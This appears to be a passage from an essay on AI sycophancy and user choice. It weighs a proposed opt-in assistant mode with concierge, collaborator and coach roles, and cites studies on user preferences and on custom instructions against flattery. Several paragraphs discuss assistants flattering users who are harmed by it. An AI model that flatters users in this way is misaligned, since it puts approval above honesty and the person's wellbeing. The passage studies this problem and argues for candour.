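Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. The user picks one of three roles for the assistant. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks a problem through with her, and a coach challenges her when it matters. If the assistant pushes back, it briefly explains why, citing her stated goals or the evidence. She can overrule it, change the goal or switch roles.

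Suppose the woman has told her coach that she wants to stay close to her family, and then asks for help with a message cutting off her sister. The coach could remind her of that goal, point out that she still doesn't know why her sister stayed away, and ask whether she wants to find out first. If she says no, it writes the message. The proposal answers much of the complaint about paternalism because the coach applies her standard instead of the company's.

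The override leaves one problem unsolved. A user who asked for a coach on Sunday can dismiss it on Monday night, when she is angry and most needs it. If she can't dismiss it, the choice she made on Sunday overrules what she wants on Monday. A company could compromise by delaying any change of role until the next day, but Anderson and colleagues don't discuss this. They admit that an opt-in design can still steer people through its defaults, labels and layout, and they want outsiders to be able to audit those.

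Anderson and colleagues would limit how an assistant can encourage a user to escalate a conflict. Those limits protect people like the sister, so they can't depend entirely on the user's permission. On this point the mode does rely on someone else's judgment.

### Who would switch it on

There is little direct evidence. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people played a negotiation game with different kinds of AI help. Afterwards, 107 said they would prefer an adviser next time, 47 a delegate that acted for them and 37 a coach, although the delegate had produced the best results. Some explained that they trusted their own decisions more. A bargaining game is very different from a family quarrel, but the result suggests that coaching may appeal to a minority, and that people don't always pick the help that serves them best.

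Some users already write custom instructions to make their assistant less sycophantic. By a rough keyword count, about 8% of the discussions in Noshin and colleagues' data concerned such instructions. One user had set ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and correct errors gently, and was pleased with it. Unlike these users, people who haven't noticed the flattery have no reason to look for the setting, and many people never look at settings at all. Willison remarks that many ChatGPT users stayed with GPT-4o because it was the default.

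A candid assistant need not lose its users' goodwill. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that people were about equally satisfied with a model that took an affirmative position and one that took a critical position. They preferred the model that shared their opinion, but the correlations were weak (0.22 and −0.14), so agreement explained at most about 5% of the differences in satisfaction. Isley and colleagues' kinder rewording of unwelcome verdicts also suggests that an assistant can be candid and keep its users' goodwill. Neither study followed people long enough to see whether they kept using an assistant that disagreed with them.

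### What the two sides disagree about

The dispute is partly about facts. Defenders of choice expect most people who pick a warm assistant to still approve of it later, while critics expect many to regret it. Following the same users for a year could show which expectation is more accurate.

Other parts of the disagreement would remain even then. The two sides differ over whether it is worse for a company to withhold comfort from someone who needs it or to flatter someone who is harmed by it. Those who fear the first mistake want proof of harm before a company overrides a user's choice, while those who fear the second want evidence of benefit before it offers validation to hundreds of millions of people. They also differ over how much weight the sister should have in a conversation she isn't part of.

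There is less disagreement about whether people should have options. The #keep4o campaigners wanted to pick their model, and Anderson and colleagues want users to pick a role. The harder question is how an assistant should treat users who haven't picked anything, which is probably most of them. Anderson and colleagues would leave the default in place for these users, so the son would get a coach at two in the morning only if he had already asked for one.
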